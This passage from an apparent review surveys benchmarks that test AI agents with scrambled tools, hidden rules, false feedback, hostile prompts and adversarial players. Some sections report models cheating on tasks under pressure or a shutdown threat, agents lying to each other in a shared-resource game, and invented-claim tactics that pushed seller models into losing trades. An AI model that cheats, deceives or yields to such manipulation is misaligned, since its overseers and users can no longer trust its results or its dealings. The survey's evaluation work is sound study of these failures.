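- parameter names, which become labels such as arg_0
- the names of the fields in the output
- the words for success and failure, which become two random tokens

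The commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and quitting keep their plain names, and the task descriptions stay in plain language. If the agent calls a function with the wrong parameters, a readable error message lists the coded parameters the function expects and their types. As in TurnBench, the agent can trust the information it sees but has to work out what that information refers to.

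Toh and colleagues tested 15 models on 20 sets of five tasks. On average, the models completed all five tasks in 93% of the sets with plain names and 32% with scrambled names. This drop is steeper than the drop in the number of tasks solved, from 4.9 to 2.3 out of five, because one failed task makes the whole set count as failed.

The average also combines very different results. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every scrambled set, while six models completed none. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 10%.

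Toh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that most models depend on meaningful names and explore poorly without them. But many models ended their exploration with the quit command. In the scrambled conditions, all of GPT-5.4's failures ended this way rather than by running out of actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its lowest reasoning setting completed 55% of the scrambled sets and quit the rest. At its highest setting, it completed all of them. A low score can therefore mean that a model quit a search it could have finished, and removing the quit command would show how often this happens.

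Exploration also takes actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 25 actions for a set of five tasks with plain names and 81 with scrambled ones. Its score on the scrambled tasks was perfect, but it would have failed if the tester had based the action budget on the plain version.

The benchmark's most striking figure, an average of 3%, comes from a condition that, on top of scrambling, changes some of the names between tasks, makes some actions time out at random, and gives some tasks a deadline of ten actions. The effect of scrambling alone is the difference between 93% and 32%.

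### Searching everywhere instead of following the trail

Between tasks, the harness rotates seven of the 28 function names, giving each of those functions the next name in the cycle. Players can recover with little effort if they have kept good notes.

When three names swap meanings in a circle, a player with notes on the old meanings can use each wrong result to find the next name to try. Suppose that at first, name A reads files, B lists users and C tests the network. After the change, B reads files, C lists users and A tests the network. A player who wants to read a file calls A, as before, and gets a network test. The player sees in the notes that C used to test the network, so the player calls C and gets the list of users. B used to give that list, so the player calls B and reads the file.

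With seven names in the circle, this takes at most six extra calls, while trying the other names at random takes an average of 14. Each task needs four functions, and there is about a 71% chance that at least one of them has moved. Recovery therefore takes an expected 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, extra actions per task.

After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 actions per task beyond the five needed for the solution, and Claude Sonnet 5 used about 32. Toh and colleagues divide these numbers by 4.25, the necessary number of extra actions, and report ratios of 5.6 and 7.5. These ratios overstate the problem somewhat, because the models also used more than five actions when no names changed. If we count only the actions that the changes added, the ratios are about 4.4 and 4.8. The calculation also assumes that the player has identified all 28 functions before the first change, but neither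 model had, and on average they had used 21 or 22.

Toh and colleagues avoided these difficulties with a more direct test. They checked whether a model that had just found a changed name called the next name on the trail within three actions. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected from random choice among the names it knew. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, slightly better than the 10.6% expected by chance. Both models had a map that showed where to look next, but they made little or no apparent use of it.

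Poor record-keeping could also explain these results, so the researchers gave some models a stored table of which name did what. With the table, Gemini repeated itself less and completed all the sets with changing names, up from 90%. But it still followed the trail only 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% by chance. Similarly, Sonnet wasted fewer calls at higher reasoning settings but didn't follow the trail any more often.

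Weaker models sometimes failed to detect the change. Qwen 3.6 27B had been using one function to search for files. After that function moved to another name, the old name returned an empty list, and the model kept calling it with different search patterns, reasoning that the file might have a number in its name. A working search tool can also return an empty list, so the result didn't reveal the change.

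### Withheld rules

The most severe option is to leave out the rules. *DiG-bench* consists of 70 text games, each with its own invented laws. The game's state appears as a short string of characters, and the prompt doesn't explain what the actions do or how to win a level. In one game, the player learns to turn a carried "n" into a bridge, then meets a barrier that is too wide for it. Many games have a creative mode where experiments don't use up the level's steps. The player can use this mode to discover that standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long.

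Claude Opus 5, the best of the eight models that played the full set in mid-2026, won 50 of the 70 games, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Each game had at least one person who won it on their first attempt, so no game requires knowledge that a player can't obtain.

The researchers also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without a short description of the rules. The description explained how the game worked and how to win, but gave no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them. In the remaining game, it got through two of the eight levels without the rules and seven with them. It also almost stopped using creative mode once it had the rules.

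This comparison shows that Gemini could read the strings, plan ahead and produce legal moves, since the rules wouldn't have helped it otherwise. The limits on each run also explain few of its losses. Gemini lost 52 games without the rules, but only four of its runs reached the cost limit, which the researchers counted as a loss. None of its runs lost earlier moves because the history had become too long.

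The comparison doesn't show which part of discovery went wrong. A player without rules has to choose useful experiments, remember the results and draw the right conclusions from them. The researchers had the impression that Gemini played worse as the history grew, which suggests that keeping track of results was part of the problem. A tester could check this by giving the model a concise, accurate record of its experiments while still withholding the rules. The description also covered both how the game works and what the goal is. A third condition that revealed only the goal would show how many losses came from not knowing what to aim for.

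Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every set of tasks with scrambled commands in *ScrambleToolBench* but won only about a quarter of the *DiG-bench* games. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that the scrambled commands are ordinary computer tools. A model already knows what kinds of function to expect and only has to match them to the names. In *DiG-bench*, it also has to come up with the possibilities, such as lilies growing only on the graves of roses. Presentation affects the score even there. When the researchers built five text games modelled on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Gemini cleared every level.

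Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, guesses that models will match people on *DiG-bench* by mid-2027. The benchmark doesn't yet give a clear human score to match, because the 100% human figure combines the successes of different players, many of them keen puzzle-solvers. Most model results also come from a single run per game, so a difference of one or two wins between models means little.

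## Giving the player false feedback

When a tester corrupts the feedback, the player can no longer rely on every answer being true, as it could under a hidden mapping. The game works out the true answer as usual, and the harness replaces some answers before the player sees them. The harness should record both versions, or nobody can tell afterwards which answers were false.

Some games contain false feedback that nobody planned. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), one copy of a model tries to identify a secretly chosen Wikipedia paragraph by asking yes/no questions, and another copy answers. The player gets just enough questions to single out one paragraph, such as six for 64 paragraphs, so it has none left to check an answer. The weakest model gave 34 answers that the judges unanimously marked as wrong. In 32 of them, it said "No" to something stated in the paragraph's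 first sentence, although its instructions warned against defaulting to "No". If each answer has even a 5% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 74% of the time. A tester who uses a model to answer the player's questions should measure its error rate before adding false answers on purpose.

### Kinds of false feedback

The tester first decides whether to give false answers at random or, to test the worst case, when they do the most damage. Mathematicians study the Rényi–Ulam game, a guessing game with a limited number of lies, and *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) notes that the lies raise the number of questions a player needs.

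A higher rate of false answers doesn't always make a game harder. If yes/no answers are false half the time at random, they give the player no information. If they are always false, a player who knows this can reverse them. Reversing doesn't work for a calculator that is always wrong, because knowing that 17 is wrong doesn't reveal the right number.

False feedback also differs in whether an agent can detect it by repeating the call. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) corrupted at most one tool result per maths problem, so an agent that repeated the call got the true value, which would expose the fault. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a calculator that stored each wrong value and returned it again, so repeating a calculation would only make the wrong value look more trustworthy.

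Some false answers are easier to spot than others. When a tool in *When Tools Lie* solved x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and returned only the root 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions. But 156/5 doesn't look odd as the value of an integral that equals 104/3. The researchers' labels don't always match what a player could notice. They classed a remainder of 0 instead of 1 as an "obvious" corruption, but a player who hasn't done the division has no reason to find 0 stranger than 1.

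Finally, the tester decides what to tell the player. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, warned players of a grid game that observations might be wrong but didn't say how often. The table compares Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's choices with those in the two tool experiments and in Yin and colleagues' coin puzzle.

| Task | What is false | How often | Does asking again help? | What the player knows |
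|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin puzzle | The result of a weighing | Once in ten weighings | Yes | The fault and its rate |
| Grid game | Some of the cells in view | Up to 20% of cells | Probably | That observations may be wrong |
| Wikipedia search | The page behind the text | Every search, in the main test | No | Nothing |
| Maths tools | One tool result | At most once per problem | Yes | Nothing |

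### The coin puzzle

To find the heavy coin among the 100, the player names two groups of coins to compare and receives only "Balance" or "Imbalance", not which side is heavier. If every result were true, seven weighings would be enough, because each one can rule out about half of the remaining coins.

Suppose the player weighs coins 1–25 against coins 26–50 and gets "Imbalance". The heavy coin should then be among the first 50. If this is the one false result in ten, the coin is actually among the other 50, and a player who keeps halving the first group will never find it. The player can detect the mistake by weighing the last remaining candidate against another coin. The result will be "Balance", which couldn't happen if the candidate were heavy and the result were true. By then the player has used eight weighings.

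Yin and colleagues gave 19 models six puzzles in each of two settings. One setting allowed ten weighings and one attempt at the answer, and the other allowed twenty weighings and two attempts. The table shows nine of the results.

| Model | Ten weighings, one attempt | Twenty weighings, two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
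| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| o1 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Students of mathematics, physics and computer science solved all the puzzles in the benchmark's easy group, which includes this one, in both settings.

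A player who ignored the warning and halved the coins in seven weighings would still be right about 30% of the time, because the false result would sometimes fall in one of the three weighings left over. One or two correct answers out of six are therefore no evidence that a model dealt with the fault, but five or six are good evidence, since a player who ignored the warning would get that many only about 1% of the time.

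The six models that ran without extended thinking found no coins in 36 attempts with ten weighings. Simply halving the coins each time would have done far better, so the models must have had trouble with the search itself as well as with the false result. A version with a reliable balance would show how much each problem contributed, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The closest type of puzzle it includes has a reliable balance and 152 coins, one heavy and one light. o4-mini solved none of the six puzzles of this type with ten weighings, although it had found every heavy coin with the faulty balance, so a puzzle with false feedback isn't necessarily harder than one with reliable feedback.

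Yin and colleagues estimate that the faulty balance requires at least 10 or 11 weighings, so the shorter setting leaves none to spare. With twenty weighings, a player can afford to repeat each one. In each run of ten, the player makes five different weighings twice each. Only one pair of results will disagree, so the player can trust the other four. Two runs give eight reliable results, one more than the player needs to find the coin.

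Claude Sonnet 4's drop from five puzzles to two is therefore surprising. The longer setting contains two false results instead of one, so a model that stopped checking after finding the first would miss the second. With six puzzles in each setting, the drop could also be chance.

### The grid game

In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game, the player moves around a small map, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees a five-by-five window of cells centred on its position. The harness shows some of these cells as the wrong tile or an unknown symbol. It sets an error rate between 0 and 20% for each game, so on average two or three of the 25 cells are wrong or unreadable.

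Hazards can also spread to neighbouring cells at any step. Every 25 steps the game's conditions shift, which can make moves less reliable, and every 50 steps the player may jump to another place. After 100 steps, the player's moves can become more likely to fail, and its sensing can use more resources.

Only the misreported cells are false feedback. When a move fails, the failure is real and the player can see it in the game's log. A view of a cell that later became a hazard was accurate at the time, but the player can't easily tell an outdated view from a false one. If a cell looked empty before and looks like a hazard now, the first view may have been wrong, the second may be wrong, or the hazard may have spread.

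Each model played 50 games on each size of map, with all the disturbances switched on. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 won one game in 150. It spent an unusually large share of its early moves, and most of its energy, on triggering tiles instead of looking around. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that the other models get worse as the map grows, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro won more often on the largest map than on the middle one. With 50 games per model on each map, differences of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

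These scores don't show the effect of the false observations, because so much else was changing. The researchers also varied one disturbance at a time with the others switched off. Moderate noise appeared to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper suggests that some noise may improve how agents adapt. But each result comes from only five games, too few to show that false observations help any model, since a single extra win raises the score by 20 percentage points.

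Two features of the setup lower scores for reasons unrelated to trust. The default map contains only two of the three key fragments. The third must come from a hidden cell or a "rule tile", which produces a fragment at most half the time, so luck decides some games. The harness also makes it hard to compare observations. Repeated looks would normally help with random noise, but the prompt contains only the current view, recent actions and a log of notable events, with small parts of earlier views. The player must reply with a single action and can't record that a cell has looked empty twice. Letting the player keep notes would make this a fairer test of whether models can handle noise.

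### When false feedback is worse than none

Comparing true feedback with false feedback shows how much damage the false answers do, but not whether the agent would have been better off without any feedback. Zhang, Wan and colleagues added a third condition with no feedback.

The agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia pages, in at most eight steps. The prompt, available actions and model settings stayed the same, and only the text returned by a search changed. In the clean condition, the agent got the text it had asked for. In the no-feedback condition, the harness withheld the text, so the agent had to rely on what it already knew. In the shuffled condition, the agent got paragraphs from other pages.

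The researchers used two sets of tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one page. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. FEVER has claims that the agent must judge against evidence, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

| Task and model | Clean | No feedback | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
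| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

False feedback was worse than no feedback in every case. For GPT-4o, a working search tool added 13 points and a corrupted one took away 50. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a tester can compare no feedback, accurate feedback and false feedback in any game.

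The shuffled paragraphs were real Wikipedia text falsely presented as the result of the search. The researchers also ran a small test in which the answers themselves were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B attempted 100 school maths problems with a calculator whose whole-number results were off by about 10%. It got 83% right with a working calculator, 52% without calculator results and 14% with the corrupted ones.

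Zhang, Wan and colleagues describe the problem as too much trust in false evidence, but the results on the search tasks may have another cause. With shuffled text, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out of steps. The FEVER scores also suggest this. The task has at most three possible verdicts, so random guessing would be right at least a third of the time, but the agents scored 11% and 3%. In many runs they probably gave no verdict or decided that they lacked evidence. An agent that keeps searching because nothing fits isn't being too trusting, and a tester can tell the two failures apart by counting unanswered questions and requiring an answer at the last step.

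Further tests with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA changed the kind of false feedback. When every search returned a misleading page related to the question, the model scored 9.5, slightly better than with shuffled text. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked, it scored 39.1, close to its clean score of 44.8. The score therefore depended much more on whether the false feedback continued than on whether it looked relevant. In another of the paper's experiments, however, a single corrupted first search caused a large share of the total damage to the same model. GPT-4o withstood a single corrupted search much better. The difference between Qwen's two results may come from the text that replaced the first search result, so a tester studying recovery should vary that text separately from the number of false results.

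### Making the agent check

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi studied whether agents catch a single false result. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 maths problems with tools for tasks such as solving equations, and compared four policies:

- No check: the agent submits its answer as usual.
- Required review: after the agent submits, the harness always asks it to check its reasoning, its use of tools and its answer, and to submit again.
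- Optional reviewer: the agent may ask a fresh copy of the model to check a result.
- Optional test: the agent may use a tool that checks a result by a different method, such as putting a solution back into the equation.

The agents had no warning that a result might be false. They were also instructed to use the tools instead of doing arithmetic or algebra by hand, so an agent that accepted a wrong result was partly following instructions.

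| Policy | Haiku, one false result | Sonnet, one false result | True results wrongly distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72% (21 of 29) | 81% (22 of 27) | Not measured |
| Required review | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) | 1 of 31 trials for each model |
| Optional reviewer | 79% (23 of 29) | 80% (20 of 25) | None |
| Optional test | 79% (23 of 29) | 85% (22 of 26) | None |

The last column comes from trials in which every tool result was true. In the no-check version of these trials, both models got every graded answer right, so the false results caused their errors.

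The optional checks helped little because the agents seldom used them. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 trials with a false result, and the testing tool in 19 of 55. Some agents checked in their own way, for example by redoing the calculation. Agents with an optional reviewer were right in all 37 trials in which they did any kind of check, and in 6 of the 17 in which they did none. Agents may check mainly when a result already looks suspicious, so more checking might not have raised the score by the same amount.

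In one trial, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The tool returned 0, although the answer is 1. When the reviewer was optional, Sonnet correctly calculated the sum as 7,240 but still accepted the remainder of 0. When the review was required, Sonnet did the division itself, found the error and ran the tool again. This time the tool returned 1.

The required review got a perfect score, but in 11 of the 55 trials the agent repeated the identical call and got the true value, so it may have recovered without noticing anything wrong. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools. A much harder test would return the same wrong value every time, on problems the model couldn't solve alone.

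### Believing lies and doubting truths

An agent can lose by believing a false answer or by doubting a true one. It can make the same two errors when the false information comes from another player. The table shows what the agent can gain or lose each time it gets an answer.

| | The player trusts it | The player checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | The player gains information at no extra cost | The player spends a move, and loses the information if it wrongly rejects the answer |
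| The answer is false | The player acts on a mistake | The player can avoid the mistake, if the check works |

A test with only false answers doesn't measure whether a player accepts true ones. A player who rejects every answer gets a perfect score on it but would be useless in an ordinary game. In a game with 90 true answers and 10 false ones, that player would throw away all 90 true answers to avoid the 10 false ones.

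An automatic check in *Don't Blindly Trust It* blocked every false result but also discarded many true ones. For each search, the harness drew two results independently and passed one to the agent only if the two texts were similar enough. Otherwise it reported no results. The check accepted about half of the searches when 30% of results were false, and 8% when 70% were false. These figures are close to the chance that two independent results are both true, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% in the first case and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% in the second. If one result was true and the other false, the check discarded both. At the higher rate of false results, it therefore discarded about 70% of the true results that a single search would have provided.

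Whether this check helped depended on how well the agent could do without the evidence. With 70% false results, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8. Llama scored only 2.9 without feedback, so it could do little on its own. Similarly, the check raised Qwen's success rate by 27 percentage points on the questions it could answer from memory, and lowered it by about one point on the others.

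Warning the agent that the tool might be unreliable had a smaller but more consistent effect, adding 1.4 to 5.7 points for the two models. Zhang, Wan and colleagues report this only for conditions in which at least 30% of the results were false. They give no results for games with the warning but no false feedback, where any drop in performance would be due to needless suspicion.

Limits or penalties on checking also affect which players a test favours. In the coin puzzle, weighing the same coins again uses up one of ten or twenty weighings, so a player has to choose what to check. In the maths problems, extra checks did not count against the agent's score, which favours an agent that checks everything. A tester can correct for this by limiting the number of calls or deducting points for each one.

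An agent's wording doesn't reliably show whether it doubts an answer. Qwen2.5-7B used more words of uncertainty in searches that later failed, so it could sound doubtful while still following misleading text. It is better to count actions, such as repeating a question, trying another method or leaving an answer out of the plan. The tester can then report how often the agent acted on false answers and how often it rejected true ones.

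Measuring how often a model distrusts correct results takes many trials. In *When Tools Lie*, each model did so in one of 31 trials under the required review. That is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 17%, so the experiment can't show whether required reviews make these models too suspicious.

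## Using hostile instructions and hostile players

A tester can make a game hostile without falsifying its feedback, by adding a story, a persona or a threat to the prompt, or by including other players who lie or attack. Hostile wording is easier to study than a hostile player, because the tester can change a single paragraph and keep the board fixed, whereas each move a hostile player makes changes the rest of the game.

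### The same board with a different story

*LUDOBENCH* uses Ludo, in which players roll a die to race four pieces around a board, and landing on an opponent's piece sends it back to the start. The benchmark has 480 boards, 40 for each of twelve kinds of decision, such as whether to capture a piece or move to a safe square. The model receives the rules, the positions and the roll, and has to work out which moves are legal.

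The test for grudges uses 40 pairs of identical boards. In each pair, one board comes with a neutral note, which says there have been no conflicts, and the other with a grudge note, which says an opponent captured one of the model's pieces earlier. The table shows how often each model changed its move and how often it made the capture that would count as retaliation.

| Model | Changed its move | Retaliatory capture, neutral note | Retaliatory capture, grudge note |
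|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 33% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 20% | 73% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 57% | 57% |

Qwen-Plus changed its move on about 13 boards, but its retaliatory captures rose by only about five. At most nine of the 13 changes can have been switches to retaliation, so the grudge also changed the model's play in other ways.

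Some of the changes may also be noise. The researchers used a setting that should make a model give the same answer every time, but Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* that models run by outside providers can still give different answers. Running the neutral version twice would show how often a model changes its move when the story stays the same.

The grudge note can also give a player a good reason to change its move. An earlier capture is evidence that the opponent likes to capture, so a player might sensibly move a piece to safety. If the note also said that the die had forced the capture, the player would no longer have this reason. *LUDOBENCH* reports that its game-playing program never changed its move, but the program doesn't read the notes, so its behavior doesn't show that a good player would ignore them.

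The same program's moves are the benchmark's standard of good play. With no persona, the six models chose the program's move on only 40–46% of the boards. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because the program looks just two moves ahead and won only 59% of its games against a simple rule-based player. Comparing agreement rates with and without the grudge would be a better test of whether the story made the models play worse.

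### Personas that push the wrong way

*LUDOBENCH* also tests four personas. The aggressive player puts captures first, the greedy player advances its own pieces, the safe player avoids risk, and the unforgiving player retaliates. The table shows how often each model chose a capture over a safe square.

| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Greedy | Safe | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 75% | 88% | 72% |
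| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 23% | 15% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 21% | 9% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 53% | 40% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 71% | 80% | 63% | 39% |

The paper highlights that Haiku captured more often when told to play safely, but Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat captured more often with every persona. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma captured less often with every persona, even the aggressive one. These four models may have responded more to the presence of an extra paragraph than to its content. A tester can check this by adding a paragraph of similar length that is unrelated to strategy, such as one about the player's favourite colour.

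The effect also depends on the boards chosen, so a tester who had used only one kind would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. The aggressive persona cut Qwen-Plus's captures from 42% to 15% when the alternative was a safe square, but raised them from 20% to 93% when the alternative was bringing a piece home.

Personas also complicate scoring. The prompt still includes the instruction to choose the best move to win, which may conflict with a persona that puts captures first. The tester needs to decide in advance whether to score obedience to the persona or good play.

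### Pressure and threats

Even harmless rewording can change a score considerably. *PROOF* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, asked 18 models the same questions in different ways. A request to be concise lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points and raised another's by 14.8. The largest drop under hostile wording, which came from a false hint, was 33.2 points. A test of pressure therefore needs two controls, the original prompt and a neutral rewording.

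A model's score can fall under pressure without the model giving in to it. Under the most damaging wording, the models in *PROOF* failed between 9% and 79% of the questions they had answered correctly before. They adopted the false hint much less often, in at most 27.5% of the relevant cases. Many of the failures were refusals to choose or different wrong answers.

The choice of hostile message matters as well. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared its standard pressure message with twelve new ones, using questions that three small models could answer without pressure. Two people each wrote six of the new messages before seeing any of the models' responses. On average, the new messages did 13 to 29 percentage points less damage than the standard one, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual messages ranged from 22 points less damaging to 8 points more. Each model had only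 23 to 37 usable questions, but the averages differ enough to show that one message can't represent pressure in general.

A threat may have less effect than repeated failure and criticism. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how often models cheated on a task. Only three models cheated. They did so in 68% of episodes without pressure, 67% with a threat of shutdown, and 86% after repeated failure and criticism. The researchers had planned to analyse both kinds of pressure together and separated them only in a later, exploratory analysis, so the result needs a fresh test.

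These figures measure cheating, but a threat could change a model's accuracy without making it cheat. In a game with a known best move, a tester can measure accuracy by presenting the same positions with a threat, with a neutral sentence of the same length, and with neither. The result for repeated failure also matters for games without threats, because a very hard game makes a player fail repeatedly. Testers should check whether wins in such games came from legal play.

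### A false rule in the prompt

The prompt can also mislead the player about the rules. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, the twenty agents share a limited biosphere, and all of them lose if it runs out. The prompt leads them to believe that green energy can restore the biosphere, when it only slows the loss. The researchers call this gaslighting. It differs from corrupted feedback because the false statement is in the instructions, while the game's results remain accurate.

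In most runs, the agents couldn't see how much of the biosphere was left, so they couldn't check the claim directly. The researchers also ran a version that showed the true amount at every step. When the biosphere started large, agents who could see the amount preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents who couldn't. When it started small, agents who could see the amount attacked each other less. Neither change affected how the games ended, and each condition had only five runs.

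A figure that never rises is evidence against the false rule, but it also shows the agents how much they can still use. The agents may have used more because they saw plenty left, without doubting the rule. The main experiments include no version with the true rules, so they can't show how much harm the false rule did.

The agents, all run by GPT-5 mini, also deceived each other. Their announcements about the next attack didn't match their actions 44% of the time when the prompt said nothing about lying, and 65% of the time when it allowed lying. The researchers count every mismatch as a lie, including an announced attack that never happened. But agents announce their plans a turn in advance, and the situation can change before they act, so some mismatches may be changes of plan. Asking each agent for its private plan when it makes an announcement would help distinguish lies from changes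 of plan. The clearest betrayals, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked, made up no more than about 2% of announcements.

### Flipped choices in a stag hunt

A stag hunt is a game about trust. Hunters can catch a stag only if enough of them take part, but each can catch a hare alone. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had small groups of language models play it. In their main version, five copies of the same model play, and at least three must hunt the stag to catch it.

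| Player's choice | At least three choose stag | Fewer than three choose stag |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 points | 0 points |
| Hare | 2 points | 2 points |

Stag is the better choice if there is more than a 50% chance that at least two of the other four players will choose it. If each of the four chooses stag independently and with the same probability, that probability must be above about 39%.

The players choose in turn, and each posts its choice with a short reason. At the start, the harness secretly selects some players as "corrupted". It swaps every choice these players make, changing stag to hare and hare to stag. It then has the model write a reason that fits the new choice, and shows the other players only the altered message. The altered choice also counts in the result. The prompt doesn't mention any of this, but it does suggest that players consider whether they trust the others.

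A hunt needs three choices of stag, so if all five players choose stag, it succeeds with two corrupted players but fails with three. The success rate fell from 97% with one corrupted player to 12% with four. But Liu and colleagues found that 78% of the hunts with four corrupted players would have succeeded if the players' original choices had counted. Most of the drop therefore came from the harness reversing moves, not from players losing trust in each other.

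The reversal can also reward a group for giving up. If all five players chose hare and four were corrupted, the harness would turn four choices into stag and the hunt would succeed. A cleaner test of false messages would alter what the other players see but carry out the original choices.

Liu and colleagues ran no five-player games without corruption, so the drop from 97% to 78% compares games with four corrupted players to games with one. They also compared two kinds of corruption, using three of their seven models. When the harness replaced choices at random instead of always reversing them, first-round success rose from 61% to 82%, which is unsurprising because a random replacement is still stag half the time. The difference had disappeared by the third round.

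A player who follows a false message may not have noticed that the source is unreliable, or may have noticed and followed the message anyway. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested the ability to judge reliability separately, by measuring how often models could identify the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. On one set of questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, two small Qwen models succeeded 40–52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A tester could also ask players in a stag hunt with false messages which peer is most reliable.

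### Bargaining against invented claims

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues created a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefits both sides, and either can walk away. A seller that gives up all ten beans for $30 loses $10, because it valued them at $40.

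The researchers had a language model generate about 30,000 hostile tactics using ideas from about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, including many unrelated to bargaining. Many of the tactics relied on odd claims about rules, emergencies or technical limits that supposedly forced a low price. GPT-5 played the buyer and used these tactics against three models playing the seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2% of games, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

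GPT-5 made no losses in 1,000 ordinary games against itself. If its usual loss rate were 0.5%, it would get through that many games without a loss less than 1% of the time, so the tactics probably caused its losses. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline for the other two sellers, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may come from ordinary bad bargaining.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the odd tactics worked because safety training mostly covers tactics that work on people. They say the models resisted familiar bargaining tactics, but they give no loss rates for those tactics. Testing an equal number of ordinary tactics in the same market would test their explanation.

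The average loss rate may also understate the danger from a determined opponent, who would repeat the tactics that worked instead of choosing at random. A tester can estimate this danger by trying the most successful tactics again in new games, because some of the 30,000 tactics will have succeeded once by luck. Reporting the average price would also help, because a tactic that lowers the price from $6 to $4.10 costs the seller most of its profit but doesn't count as a loss.

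### A difficult player in an interactive story

Ma and colleagues tested language models as narrators of interactive stories. They turned the plots of 100 films into stories, each with a list of initial facts and rules about what must or must not happen. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a difficult character who might try to skip ahead or accuse someone without evidence. In this role, it received only information its character could have. Gemini also checked the narrator's replies, and the first confirmed contradiction ended the story. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns in 42% of the stories.

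The researchers also paired one narrator, GPT-4o mini, with a cooperative player to see how much the player's behaviour mattered. GPT-5.4 mini was the checker in both conditions.

| Result for GPT-4o mini | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 22 | 46 |
| Stories completed or still going at 100 turns | 5 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
| Contradicted an established fact | 60% | 56% |
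| Broke a plot rule | 26% | 9% |
| Ignored the player's action | 13% | 18% |

Most stories failed even with the cooperative player, so hostility wasn't the narrator's main problem. But the difficult player more than doubled the narrator's failure rate, from 1.8 to about 4.3 failures per 100 turns. The share of failed stories rose less sharply, from 81% to 95%, because even a modest failure rate ends most stories within 100 turns.

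A narrator can also survive longer by advancing the plot slowly. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but covered only 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15% in 16 turns. A test that reports only survival would favour a narrator that stalls.

The scores also depend on which model checks the stories, so scores from different checkers aren't interchangeable. GPT-4o mini had five successful stories when Gemini 2.5 Flash checked them and none when GPT-5.2 did. The checking was still mostly sound, since human reviewers disputed only four of 100 final results for this narrator.

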